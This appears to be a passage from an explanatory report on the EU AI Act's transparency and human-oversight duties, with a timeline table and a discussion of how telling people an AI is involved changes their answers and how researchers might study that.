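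The EU rule that people must be told when they are interacting with a chatbot took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026, according to Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline*. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that the transparency rules apply regardless of a system's risk class.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that people are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Supplier | 2 August 2026 |
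| Tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work | Employer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| Tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them | Organization using the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Supplier | 2 December 2027; August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems | Organization using the system | 2 December 2027; August 2028 for Annex I products |

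Under the EU AI Act, AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance generally counts as high-risk, so the Act doesn't yet require employers to tell workers about it unless the workers interact with it directly. Other laws may require notice sooner. Klockmann and colleagues mention, for example, that Spain requires digital platforms to inform workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect pay and access to work.

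Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, recognize problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An organization could meet all these conditions and still have reviewers who approve drafts without reading them. Article 14 doesn't itself require random audits of their work.

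The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage with a database. In most cases, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs must identify them. The logs make a false statement easier to trace, but they don't prove that either person looked carefully. Organizations that use high-risk systems must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which could help auditors check reviewers' statements.

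### Giving notice without losing candour

People have good reason to want to know when an AI is listening to them, judging them or learning from them. But in the ultimatum-game experiments, this knowledge changed how people behaved. Job applicants also described themselves as more analytical when told that an AI would assess them. A company that gives people the information they are owed may therefore get different answers than it would have without telling them.

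The effect of telling people about an AI depends on the situation. People who read dishonest advice lied about equally whether or not they knew that an AI had written it. Much may also depend on what people are left to guess. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would learn, and they expect that people who knew its goal would adapt to it. For example, people might reject more low offers if they thought the AI was trying to maximize its own earnings. A fuller explanation could correct mistaken guesses but wouldn't necessarily make people behave as they would without an AI.

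Withholding notice from people who are owed it would be wrong, and it might not produce candid answers. Applicants who only suspect that an algorithm is assessing them may adjust their behavior to it.

An organization can tell everyone that an AI is involved and randomly assign people different explanations of what it does. This would show how the explanations affect people's answers. It couldn't show the effect of disclosing the AI's involvement, because everyone would be told.

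Researchers could use the start of the EU's chatbot rules to study the basic notice. Some companies may have added it in August 2026, while others already displayed one. Researchers could compare how the number of errors that customers or staff admitted to the chatbot changed after that date between the two groups. They would need random audits from before and after, because admissions could rise if people became more candid or if they made more mistakes.
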